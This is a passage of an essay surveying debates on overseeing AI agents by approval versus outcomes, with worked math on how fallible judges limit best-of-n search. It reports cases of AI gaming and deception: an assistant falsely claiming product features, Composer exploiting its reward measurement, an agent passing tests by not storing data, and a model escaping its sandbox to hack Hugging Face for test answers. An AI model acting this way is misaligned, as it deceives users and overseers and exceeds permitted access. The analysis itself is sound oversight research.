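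People accept bad arguments even when nobody is trying to fool them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Christiano accepts that hidden flaws can be hard to find. An attacker can concentrate on one part of a program, while a defender has to cover all of it. But he argues that finding flaws is another search problem that AI can help with, because it is much easier to check a claim that a specific flaw exists than to find the flaw. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the attacks once somebody pointed them out. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that was still hard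 to recognise after somebody had pointed it out.

Wentworth replied that the lack of such examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them. He gave the example of jury trials, which he considers so unreliable that, he infers, lawyers often expose a flaw in the other side's case and the jury can't tell. Juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as poor evidence, so their unreliability supports his point only weakly. Christiano also had a good answer to the charge that his claim was untestable. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred. In software, they can also settle disputes by carrying out the attack.

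Even if the overseer can confirm each reported flaw, that doesn't show whether any others remain. A single example proves that a program has a flaw, but there may be no short proof that it has none. NP has the same asymmetry, because its definition requires quickly checkable evidence only for "yes" answers.

Christiano's other argument is that the easiest way to look good is often to be good. If a company does its best to make computer hardware that people will think is useful, it will typically make useful hardware, because useless hardware that passes the same tests would be much harder to make. This is plausible when buyers can run the hardware, but less clear for a plan that the overseer has to judge by reading. How far the agent can outperform the overseer depends on whether good plans are easier to find than convincing bad ones, and the answer could change as the agent gets better at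 predicting the overseer.

The two are closer on this than they appear in their exchange. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that there is probably no reward function of the kind used in training that we'd be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about methods in which the source of the reward gets smarter along with the AI, so he is not relying on an unaided person to judge everything a much more capable agent might find.

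### Yudkowsky's uncheckable outputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Eliezer in Christiano's title, makes a more extreme version of the argument in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than people in whatever field they use it. He argues that such a system searches parts of the option space that people don't, so they can't foresee all its options. He also argues that people can't tell whether an output will turn out well just by examining it, because they only partly understand the world it will affect.

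Yudkowsky's main concern is what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. People can't already do this themselves, so the AI would have to use knowledge they lack, and he concludes that they couldn't work out everything its plan would do. He writes that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be "much weaker than humans in that domain". His example is showing somebody in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that they don't know.

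But the same person could feel the cold air from a working air conditioner. Yudkowsky's argument is about judging a plan before anyone carries it out, which is also when an approval-directed agent needs its rating. He does not think waiting for the result is a solution, because a bad enough result would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Christiano called the claim that people couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where he thinks verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. Asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that it is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent it. He also mentioned software and quantum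 computers, provided the judge can use the software or run experiments on the computer. Those two examples don't apply to an overseer who has only a design, although Christiano thought designs were almost certainly easier to evaluate than to produce too.

He also rejects the idea that safety requires a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems can reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly, and each of these might be small enough to check. He said easy verification was not central to his hopes for alignment, so showing that verification is hard would not refute his whole position.

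### Three claims about what an overseer can judge

Much of this dispute runs together three claims about the overseer:

- She can judge any candidate the agent might put forward.
- She can recognise at least one candidate that is better than her own choice.
- She can judge every property that matters in the candidate she accepts.

The halting problem is a counterexample to the claim that a judge can evaluate any candidate. Christiano uses his sandpile example to defend the claim that a judge can recognise at least one good candidate. Wentworth's worries about household goods and contracted code are mainly about properties that the judge overlooks. Suppose, in an example with invented figures, that the clinic manager cares about how much time a plan saves and whether it puts urgent patients at risk.

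| Plan | Minutes saved | Can she judge the saving? | Can she judge the risk to urgent patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Evening sessions | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Automated triage | 31 | Yes | No |
| A scheduling formula she can't follow | 40 | No | No |

She cannot judge every plan, because she cannot follow the scheduling formula. She misses an opportunity as a result, but she can still get a better plan than the one she would have chosen herself. For example, she can tell that evening sessions would save eight more minutes. To benefit from the agent, she only needs to recognise some plan that is better than her own, provided that she doesn't rate a worse one higher.

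If she rates plans only by the time they save, and gives the formula a low rating because she can't follow it, the agent will choose automated triage. The clinic's patients are then safe only if the triage system happens to be safe. Her approval is a reliable guide to safety only if she can judge every property that matters in the plan she accepts. She can ensure this by rejecting any plan with a risk she can't assess. The agent would then choose evening sessions, and she would give up the other 11 minutes to know that urgent patients are safe.

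That policy works only if she knows which properties to worry about. If it never occurred to her that triage could put urgent patients at risk, the table would lack its last column, and she would confidently approve the plan. This is why Wentworth stresses knowing what to pay attention to. Christiano's reply, that she can send back whatever she is unsure of, covers the risks she knows she can't judge but not the harms she never thought to ask about.

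A reader of Wentworth's post accused him of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim, because one property of an AI system that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify is enough to prevent people from safely delegating the system's alignment. As possible examples, he suggested whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concept of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does.

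The reader answered that strategic deception covers many behaviours and that people can verify some of them. Developers could use the cases they catch to estimate how often their training methods produce deceptive systems, and stop using those methods until they understand them better. This would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't show that the system they finally accept is safe.

Wentworth's argument is strong when one undetected failure would be catastrophic, but much weaker when failures are limited and reversible, as they usually are with refrigerators. An overseer can then accept some bad candidates and still benefit overall. Yudkowsky goes further, denying that any plan for a pivotal act could be both good enough and fully checkable. Even if he is right, smaller tasks could still have good enough plans that people can check.

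### Language models that produce what they cannot judge

Experiments on language models mostly support the view that judging is easier, at least for simple facts. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise correct statements before they could produce the answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the answers faster than how to recognise them.

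Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. The two results are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. After adjusting for guessing, the model still got about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect accuracy when judging scores, compared with about half when producing them.

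The exception came when the researchers changed a fact and continued training on the new version. When asked the question, the models then gave only the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, probably because nothing in their training indicated that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of this. When asked whether a song held a particular position in the US music chart in a given week, they were less likely to reject a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten.

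Judging answers may be harder, relative to finding them, in reasoning than in factual recall. According to a summary of a 2025 talk on work by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, models' ability to verify their own outputs lags behind their improving ability to reason. This fits Wentworth's view that skill at producing something doesn't guarantee skill at judging it.

Another result in *The Future of Facts* bears on Christiano's advice to send doubtful candidates back. GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, refused most requests for answers on topics thinly covered in its training data. It was right to refuse, since its answers on those topics were almost never correct. But it was less cautious when the researchers showed it an answer and asked whether it was true. A judge like this would rarely send a candidate back, even on those topics.

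## The view that superhuman results require feedback from outcomes

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how well an overseer can judge a plan before anyone carries it out. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that it would be better for her to look at the actual outcome, because an overseer who approves an action for the results she expects is only predicting them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher and later a co-author of *MONA*, defended approval.

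### Waiting for the reply

Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. If the agent learns from approval, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give it a reward of zero at first, then reward or penalise the agent once the reply shows how good the email was. The training algorithm then attributes the reward to the earlier actions that led to it (credit assignment), so she doesn't need to know why the email worked. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a company idea after somebody has built the company.

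Ngo thinks this matters most for novel strategies, because nobody knows the value of the individual actions in them. The developers of AlphaGo only needed a rule for deciding who had won. Ngo estimates that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before training the program to play it. He concludes that an overseer who relies on approval must foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to use, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

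This claim is too strong when the overseer can rely on the agent's record, as the clinic manager could when approving a shared queue that she didn't know how to staff. But that record consists of outcomes, so the overseer would still be relying on outcomes indirectly.

Ngo also pointed out that training on approval and training on rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Suppose the agent receives the following reward for an action that leads to situation $s'$:

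$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. If we try $M$ as that value, the second term cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')\right] = M(s,a).$$

So the long-run value of every action equals its rating, and an agent that plans far ahead will choose the action the overseer rates highest. Ngo infers that training an agent on immediate ratings doesn't in itself prevent dangerous long-term plans. Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to convert ratings into rewards, since the overseer has already solved the credit assignment problem by rating each action. The converted reward also contains the overseer's opinion of every action, so the equivalence doesn't show that a reward somebody would actually write down, such as minutes of waiting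 time saved, would be as safe as her ratings.

### Shah's defence of approval

Shah agreed that training on approval is a significant handicap if people can specify the right reward for outcomes. But someone has to forecast distant outcomes, because nobody can wait 100 years to learn whether an action was good. The agent could make the forecast, but Shah would not trust it to choose what people consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need some foresight from the overseer. He also said his objection was weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. However, he expected many consequences to become clear within minutes, and most training to happen in simulation, where results are easy to observe.

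Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward for outcomes could give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably would not. In one well-known case, an AI rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling. Ngo's own analysis of tampering suggests why errors in rewards can do more damage. If the reward is too high in one situation, an ordinary agent learns to steer towards that situation from many steps away, whereas an agent trained on immediate ratings has no systematic reason to.

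Ngo replied that the errors may not be so isolated. If an overseer approves whatever she expects to produce more berries, she will approve of the agent gaining power whenever power helps it collect berries. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought the overseer could equally give that behavior a low reward, if she noticed it.

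They agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to use the organs to save five others, and he doubted that they reach this view by forecasting outcomes. This is a good reason to expect an overseer to reject familiar kinds of wrongdoing. But habits and rules of thumb are less help in choosing the best of ten thousand plans for a clinic, when most are acceptable and only a forecast can distinguish them.

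Ngo also doubted that approval prevents manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the later ones. If her prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda can influence her before the agent has written it. If her prediction is too vague for that, she may also be unable to rate the early steps of a complicated but useful plan, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

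Shah responded to the worry about novel strategies by arguing that the overseer need not be a person working alone. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and he suggested treating the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and the next AI learns from the result. An agent trained in either way could be superhuman but still less capable than its overseer, which is much slower. The agent could still propose strategies that the assisted overseer could have found but hadn't.

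He conceded that an agent more powerful than even its assisted overseer must generalise from cases the overseer can judge to cases the overseer can't. He did not expect training on approval to produce the right generalisation much more reliably than ordinary reinforcement learning, if at all.

The two also discussed a compromise in which the overseer waits to see what happened and then rates each action. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and accepted that it would reduce the handicap. But waiting gives the agent a reason to bring about results that mislead the overseer. Shah agreed that if the worry is a manipulative plan lasting a certain number of steps, the overseer shouldn't wait that long before rating.

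### Predictions that missed good options

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that relying on human "prejudgement", in which people rate actions without seeing their consequences, usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling". The agent cannot discover better strategies that its human rater underappreciates. They want rewards to come from the consequences of actions, which can include people's reactions. For example, feedback on a cake recipe could come from someone who ate the cake and said it was tasty, rather than from an expert who only judged the recipe.

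The ceiling Silver and Sutton describe is real, but an agent under it can still outperform its overseer. The clinic manager's agent was limited by the plans she underrated, yet it saved twice as many minutes as she would have saved alone. Silver and Sutton show that an agent needs feedback from outcomes to find strategies its overseer undervalues. Whether superhuman results in general require that feedback depends on how many of the best strategies people undervalue.

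People have undervalued many good options in email fundraising. Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign tested different versions of its emails on parts of a list of about 15 million people. According to Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails*, the best subject line in one test would raise $2.5 million and the worst less than $500,000. The staff often tried to predict the winners and never got it right. The blog Power Line quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report in which the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. The campaign's own writers had already come up with these options, so the difficulty was in judging which were best.

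Evidence from behavioural science is more mixed. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, academics and members of the public predicted how various interventions would affect Americans. The academics predicted changes in beliefs and support for policies better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on behaviour accurately compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, although every group of forecasters overestimated the effects. Overestimation alone need not harm an approval-directed agent, because an overseer who overrates every message by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

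In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings made before and after the rater knew the outcome. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had revealed, for example, whether the chosen television had the required resolution. A larger language model played the customers during training, and 200 people then tested the two assistants.

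| Result in the human test | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Training on immediate ratings encouraged the assistant to claim features that products didn't have, and customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned the truth. But the assistant could see product details that the customers couldn't, and an overseer with those details could have caught the false claims in advance. The experiment shows that approval is a poor guide when the rater lacks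 the facts, but it doesn't test whether outcomes can reveal strategies that an informed overseer would undervalue.

### Verifier's law

By 2025, reinforcement learning had succeeded on problems with answers that computers can check, and the argument for feedback from outcomes became more general. Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The table applies his five conditions that make a task easy to train on to the campaign emails, the clinic and a geometry problem he cites.

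| Wei's condition | Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest larger one | Email subject line, judged by donations | Clinic plan, judged by waiting times | Clinic plan, judged by predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No | No, perhaps months | Yes |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
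| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes, with enough recipients | Only over a long trial | Only if she is a good judge |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hexagon problem meets all five conditions, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests large numbers of candidates, has improved on earlier solutions to similar problems. Verifier's law doesn't clearly favour outcomes for the clinic. Waiting times are a better measure than the manager's opinion, but they take much longer to collect, while an agent can predict her opinion of ten thousand plans very quickly. The law therefore supports learning from outcomes only where they arrive quickly and in large numbers.

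Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that benchmarks failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a biased sample, and they provide little evidence of how AI would do on tasks that are hard to check.

A task can also look harder to check than it is. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 essay, describes models trying to reproduce an experiment in code. Until GPT-5, almost every attempt failed a simple test of whether the reproduction was correct. But the number of requirements each attempt met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The attempts in 2023 were so poor that a checker would have had little basis for ranking them, which made the task look unsuitable for this kind of training.

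### Deployment as the final test

Passing a check doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that software can pass and still fail because of two gaps that even a formal proof can't close. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the test assumes and those in the real world.

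In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data and returns it on request. The agent made the program six times faster by having it regenerate the data instead of storing it. The program still passed every correctness test because the test data followed a predictable pattern. Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to state that a storage program must store users' data. Real users would have discovered the problem as soon as they requested their own data.

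The argument for feedback from outcomes is strongest when the overseer doesn't know what to ask. A clinic manager might never wonder whether a new triage system puts urgent patients at risk, but she could learn of the danger from the first patient it harmed. Deployment can expose problems that earlier checks missed, but a good result doesn't prove that a system is safe, because the conditions that would make it fail may not have occurred yet. Somebody also has to notice a bad result and recognise it as a failure.

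Krentsel and colleagues recommend limiting the damage by introducing software in stages. Developers can replay old data through the new system, then run it alongside the old one without affecting users, then release it to a small group. When no responsible person is available to settle an open question, the agent should take only reversible actions. Irreversible actions should need explicit approval. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person before making its first refund of $1,000 or more.

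### The cost of learning from results

The developers of the coding tool Cursor have trained a model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison tested on users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

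Composer also learned to exploit the way its developers measured results. The developers discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so it learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems and argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is reasonable for failures that users notice, but a model that learned to please them with code that failed a year later would be much harder to catch.

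Silver and Sutton suggest a similar correction. A system would use the user's goal to choose which measurements to reward, then adjust that choice over time based on the user's satisfaction. For someone who wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a lot of learning, but the user can correct only the problems that become visible.

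Trying something can also cause harm before anyone can correct it. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated environment and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. An overseer who saw that plan in advance could have rejected it without knowing anything about the technique.

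### Choosing between approval and outcomes

The choice depends partly on how quickly results arrive and whether failures can be reversed. Suppose evening sessions would certainly save each of the clinic's patients 20 minutes, while a shared queue is equally likely to save them 40 minutes or add 10. The manager correctly expects the queue to save 15 minutes on average. If she has to commit to one plan for a year, she should choose evening sessions.

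If she can try the queue and switch to evening sessions if it fails, the queue becomes more attractive. During the trial it saves 15 minutes on average. Afterwards she has an even chance of keeping a plan that saves 40 minutes or switching to one that saves 20, for an average of 30. If the trial takes $t$ months, the average saving over the year is

$$\frac{15t + 30(12-t)}{12} = 30 - 1.25t.$$

Trying the queue is worth 28.75 minutes if the trial lasts one month. The trial is worthwhile if it gives a clear answer in less than eight months. If a failed queue were irreversible, trying it would be worth only 15 minutes, and she should reject it.

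An approval-directed agent could propose the one-month trial, and the manager could approve it because of what she would learn. So relying on approval doesn't prevent her from using outcomes, but she has to see that the queue might work. If she were certain that it would add 10 minutes, she would reject even a short trial, while an agent that learned from waiting times might try the queue anyway and discover that it saves 40 minutes. Learning from outcomes has its clearest advantage with options like this, which no overseer would approve even as an experiment. But the same agent might discover that it can reduce the recorded wait by starting the clock later, so the manager would need a measure of waiting time that the agent can't alter.

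## How much a fallible judge limits the gain from wider search

An agent can usually consider more options if it has more computing power. The clinic manager's agent, which searched ten thousand plans, could then search a million. But each extra plan is another one the manager might mistakenly rate highly. How much this matters on average depends on the size and pattern of her errors.

The simplest model is best-of-n selection, in which a system draws $n$ candidates at random and keeps the one the judge scores highest. An approval-directed agent does roughly this if it generates plans independently.

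### Scores that are partly right

Measure a candidate's true quality $G$ and the judge's score $P$ in standard deviations above or below their averages. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A perfect judge has $r = 1$, and a judge who scores at random has $r = 0$. For candidate $i$ we can then write

$$G_i = r P_i + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, Z_i,$$

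where $Z_i$ is the part of quality that the score misses. It averages zero and is independent of all the scores. The judge picks the winner $w$ by looking only at scores, so the winner's $Z$ still averages zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}[G_w] = r\,\mathbb{E}[P_w] = r M_n,$$

where $M_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ standard normal numbers. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this argument to describe the correlation as an exchange rate between computing power and capability.

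To find $M_n$, note that a particular candidate scores $x$ and beats the rest with probability density $\varphi(x)\Phi(x)^{n-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single score falls below $x$. Any of the $n$ candidates could be the winner, which gives a special case of the integral in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

$$M_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

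This has no simple general formula, and Gwern, who compared several approximations, recommends computing it numerically.

| Candidates | Expected quality with a perfect judge ($r = 1$) | Expected quality with $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

Suppose the agent's plans for the clinic save 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the manager's ratings have a correlation $r$ of 0.5 with the minutes actually saved. The plan she rates highest out of ten thousand then saves about 16.6 minutes. If her own five ideas come from the same distribution, her favourite saves about 8.5 minutes, because $M_5$ is 1.16. The agent's margin over her is therefore about 8 minutes, compared with 16 if her judgement were perfect. The margin is $6r(M_n - M_5)$, so halving the correlation halves the margin, but any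 positive correlation leaves some margin. The margin would be smaller if her ideas were better than the agent's typical plan.

### How many candidates a better judge is worth

A weak judge can make up for its errors by choosing from many more candidates. To match a perfect judge choosing from 10 candidates, a judge with $r = 0.5$ needs $0.5\,M_{n'} = 1.54$, so $M_{n'}$ has to be 3.08, which takes roughly 600 candidates. Matching a perfect judge choosing from 100 candidates takes about two million.

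A well-known shortcut uses the fact that $M_n$ is close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for very large $n$. It implies that a judge with correlation $r$ needs about $n^{1/r^2}$ candidates to match a perfect judge with $n$. With $r = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, this gives 10,000, far more than the true figure. The shortcut fails because $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is only an upper limit on $M_n$, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes in its analysis of best-of-n selection. For 10 candidates, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is 2.15, while $M_n$ is 1.54. Reddy and Karmakar found that the shortcut overstated the number of candidates needed by a factor of up to 24 when the perfect judge had 16 or fewer.

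Even so, improving the judge is often a better use of effort than widening the search. With ten thousand candidates, increasing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises expected quality from 1.93 to 2.31. Getting the same improvement from search alone would take about 300,000 candidates.

Selection depends only on how the judge ranks candidates, so stretching or squashing the judge's scores changes the ordinary correlation between those scores and the truth without changing the winner. Reddy and Karmakar therefore restate their result using the correlation measured after converting the scores to a normal scale by rank. In one of their tests, language models judging code had an ordinary correlation with the truth of only 0.12, but with 32 candidates they obtained 74% of what a perfect judge would have obtained. Teaching a judge to give more realistic scores also doesn't improve selection if the ranking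 stays the same.

### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges give no useful ranking. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a manager may only be willing to call a plan acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose that each draw is good with probability $p$, and that the judge accepts a good candidate with probability $\tau$ and a bad one with probability $f$, the false acceptance rate. The chance that a draw is both good and accepted is $a = \tau p$. The chance that the judge accepts it at all is

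$$s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

The system draws $n$ candidates independently and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The judge accepts at least one with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. Each accepted candidate is good with probability $a/s$, however many others there are, so a random pick from among them is too. The chance of ending up with a good candidate is therefore

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

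*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula and versions for several generators. Drawing more candidates makes the bracket approach 1 but leaves $a/s$ unchanged. This fraction is the judge's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are good, and the success rate cannot exceed it.

The ceiling matters most for options that would let an agent far outperform its overseer, because those are likely to be rare. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is good and the judge accepts every good one.

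| False acceptance rate | Success with 100 draws | With 1,000 draws | With 10,000 draws | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 60.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 9.5% | 63.2% | Nearly 100% | 100% |

When only about one candidate in 1,000 is good, a judge who wrongly accepts just 1% of bad candidates still accepts mostly bad ones. From 1,000 draws, the judge accepts about ten bad candidates along with the good one, so a random pick from the accepted pile is good about one time in eleven. If the judge wrongly accepted only 0.01% of bad candidates, 10,000 draws would leave about one bad candidate in the accepted pile alongside ten good ones.

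The judge must be more accurate when good options are rarer. For a 90% chance of success, the false acceptance rate $f$ can be no more than about a ninth of $p$. The limit is one in 9,000 if good options turn up once in a thousand draws, and one in nine million if they turn up once in a million. False acceptances matter less when there are few draws. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most $nf$ over $n$ draws, so with 100 draws and a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

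Rejecting good candidates does much less harm than accepting bad ones. If the judge accepts only half of the good candidates but none of the bad ones, the ceiling is still 100%, and the system needs twice as many draws. So the manager benefits from being strict. If she could cut her false acceptance rate from 1% to 0.01% but had to reject half of the good plans to do it, the ceiling would rise from 9% to 83%. This supports Christiano's advice to send back anything doubtful, as long as the bad plans are the ones that raise doubts.

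Usually nobody knows in advance how rare the good options are, but a long search suggests that they are rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when a model produces an accepted answer only after many failures, that answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with 10% of the model's answers good, and half are hard, with 0.01% good. The judge accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If it accepts the first answer, that answer has an 84% chance of being good. If it rejects 100 answers and then accepts one, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the accepted answer has about a 1% chance of being good.

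### Asking the judge again

If false acceptances are random errors, judging the same candidate several times helps a great deal. With a false acceptance rate of 1% and independent errors, at least two of three judgements will accept a bad candidate only about 0.03% of the time. Requiring a majority of three would raise the ceiling in the rare-option example from 9% to 77%.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for much worse judges. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any given bad candidate up to a third of the time, with independent errors on each attempt. Taking the majority verdict of at least $18\ln(m/\delta)$ judgements on each of $m$ candidates keeps the chance of any false acceptance below $\delta$. For ten thousand plans and a 1% risk, that is 249 judgements per plan. An agent that has learned to predict its overseer could make that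 many predictions with little compute, but they would all share any mistake she consistently makes.

The guarantee holds only if the judge is right more than half the time about every bad candidate, and good average accuracy does not ensure this. Suppose that 1.25% of bad plans fool the manager 80% of the time, and that she always rejects the others. Her average false acceptance rate is 1%, as before. But a majority of three judgements accepts these plans 89.6% of the time, which raises her overall rate to 1.12% and lowers the ceiling from 9.1% to 8.2%. Iyengar proves that repeated judging lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Consulting different judges helps only if different candidates fool different judges. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight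 language models.

### Why wider search can make results worse

In both models so far, wider search brings smaller and smaller gains but never does harm. In experiments, however, wider search often lowers the winner's true quality while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Let $h(x)$ be the average true quality of candidates with score $x$. Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, so the winner's average quality rises or falls with $h$. Wider search can do harm only if $h$ falls somewhere, so that candidates with the very highest scores are worse on average than those with merely high scores. The jointly normal model leaves out this possibility because it has $h(x) = rx$, which means that candidates with higher scores are always better on average, even if only slightly.

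This can happen with a judge who is nearly always right. Suppose the manager's ratings are perfect except that one plan in 1,000 contains a misplaced decimal point, which adds 55 standard deviations to its score and nothing to its value. Her ratings then have a correlation of 0.5 with the plans' true value, the same as the weak judge's ratings in the normal model.

| Candidates | Expected quality, normal errors ($r = 0.5$) | Expected quality, rare huge errors ($r = 0.5$) |
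|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.50 |

With 10 plans, there is almost never one with a misplaced decimal point, and she does nearly as well as a perfect judge. With 1,000, there is probably at least one, and she picks it. With 10,000, there are about 10, and she picks the best of those, so searching 10,000 plans does no more good than searching 10. The correlation is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from it alone whether wider search will help.

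A decline can occur without an error as large as a misplaced decimal point. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring good candidate and the highest-scoring bad one. If both kinds have normally distributed scores and the bad candidates' scores vary more, the bad ones eventually win as the number of candidates grows, even if they score lower on average. This would happen if, for example, good plans scored 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and bad plans scored 4 with a standard deviation of 4.

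| Plans of each kind | Expected top score among good plans | Expected top score among bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 17.0 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

This pattern is plausible when good plans resemble one another and there are many ways for a plan to be bad, some of them very attractive. If $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of good candidates, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those of bad ones, Yano and colleagues estimate that bad candidates catch up at around

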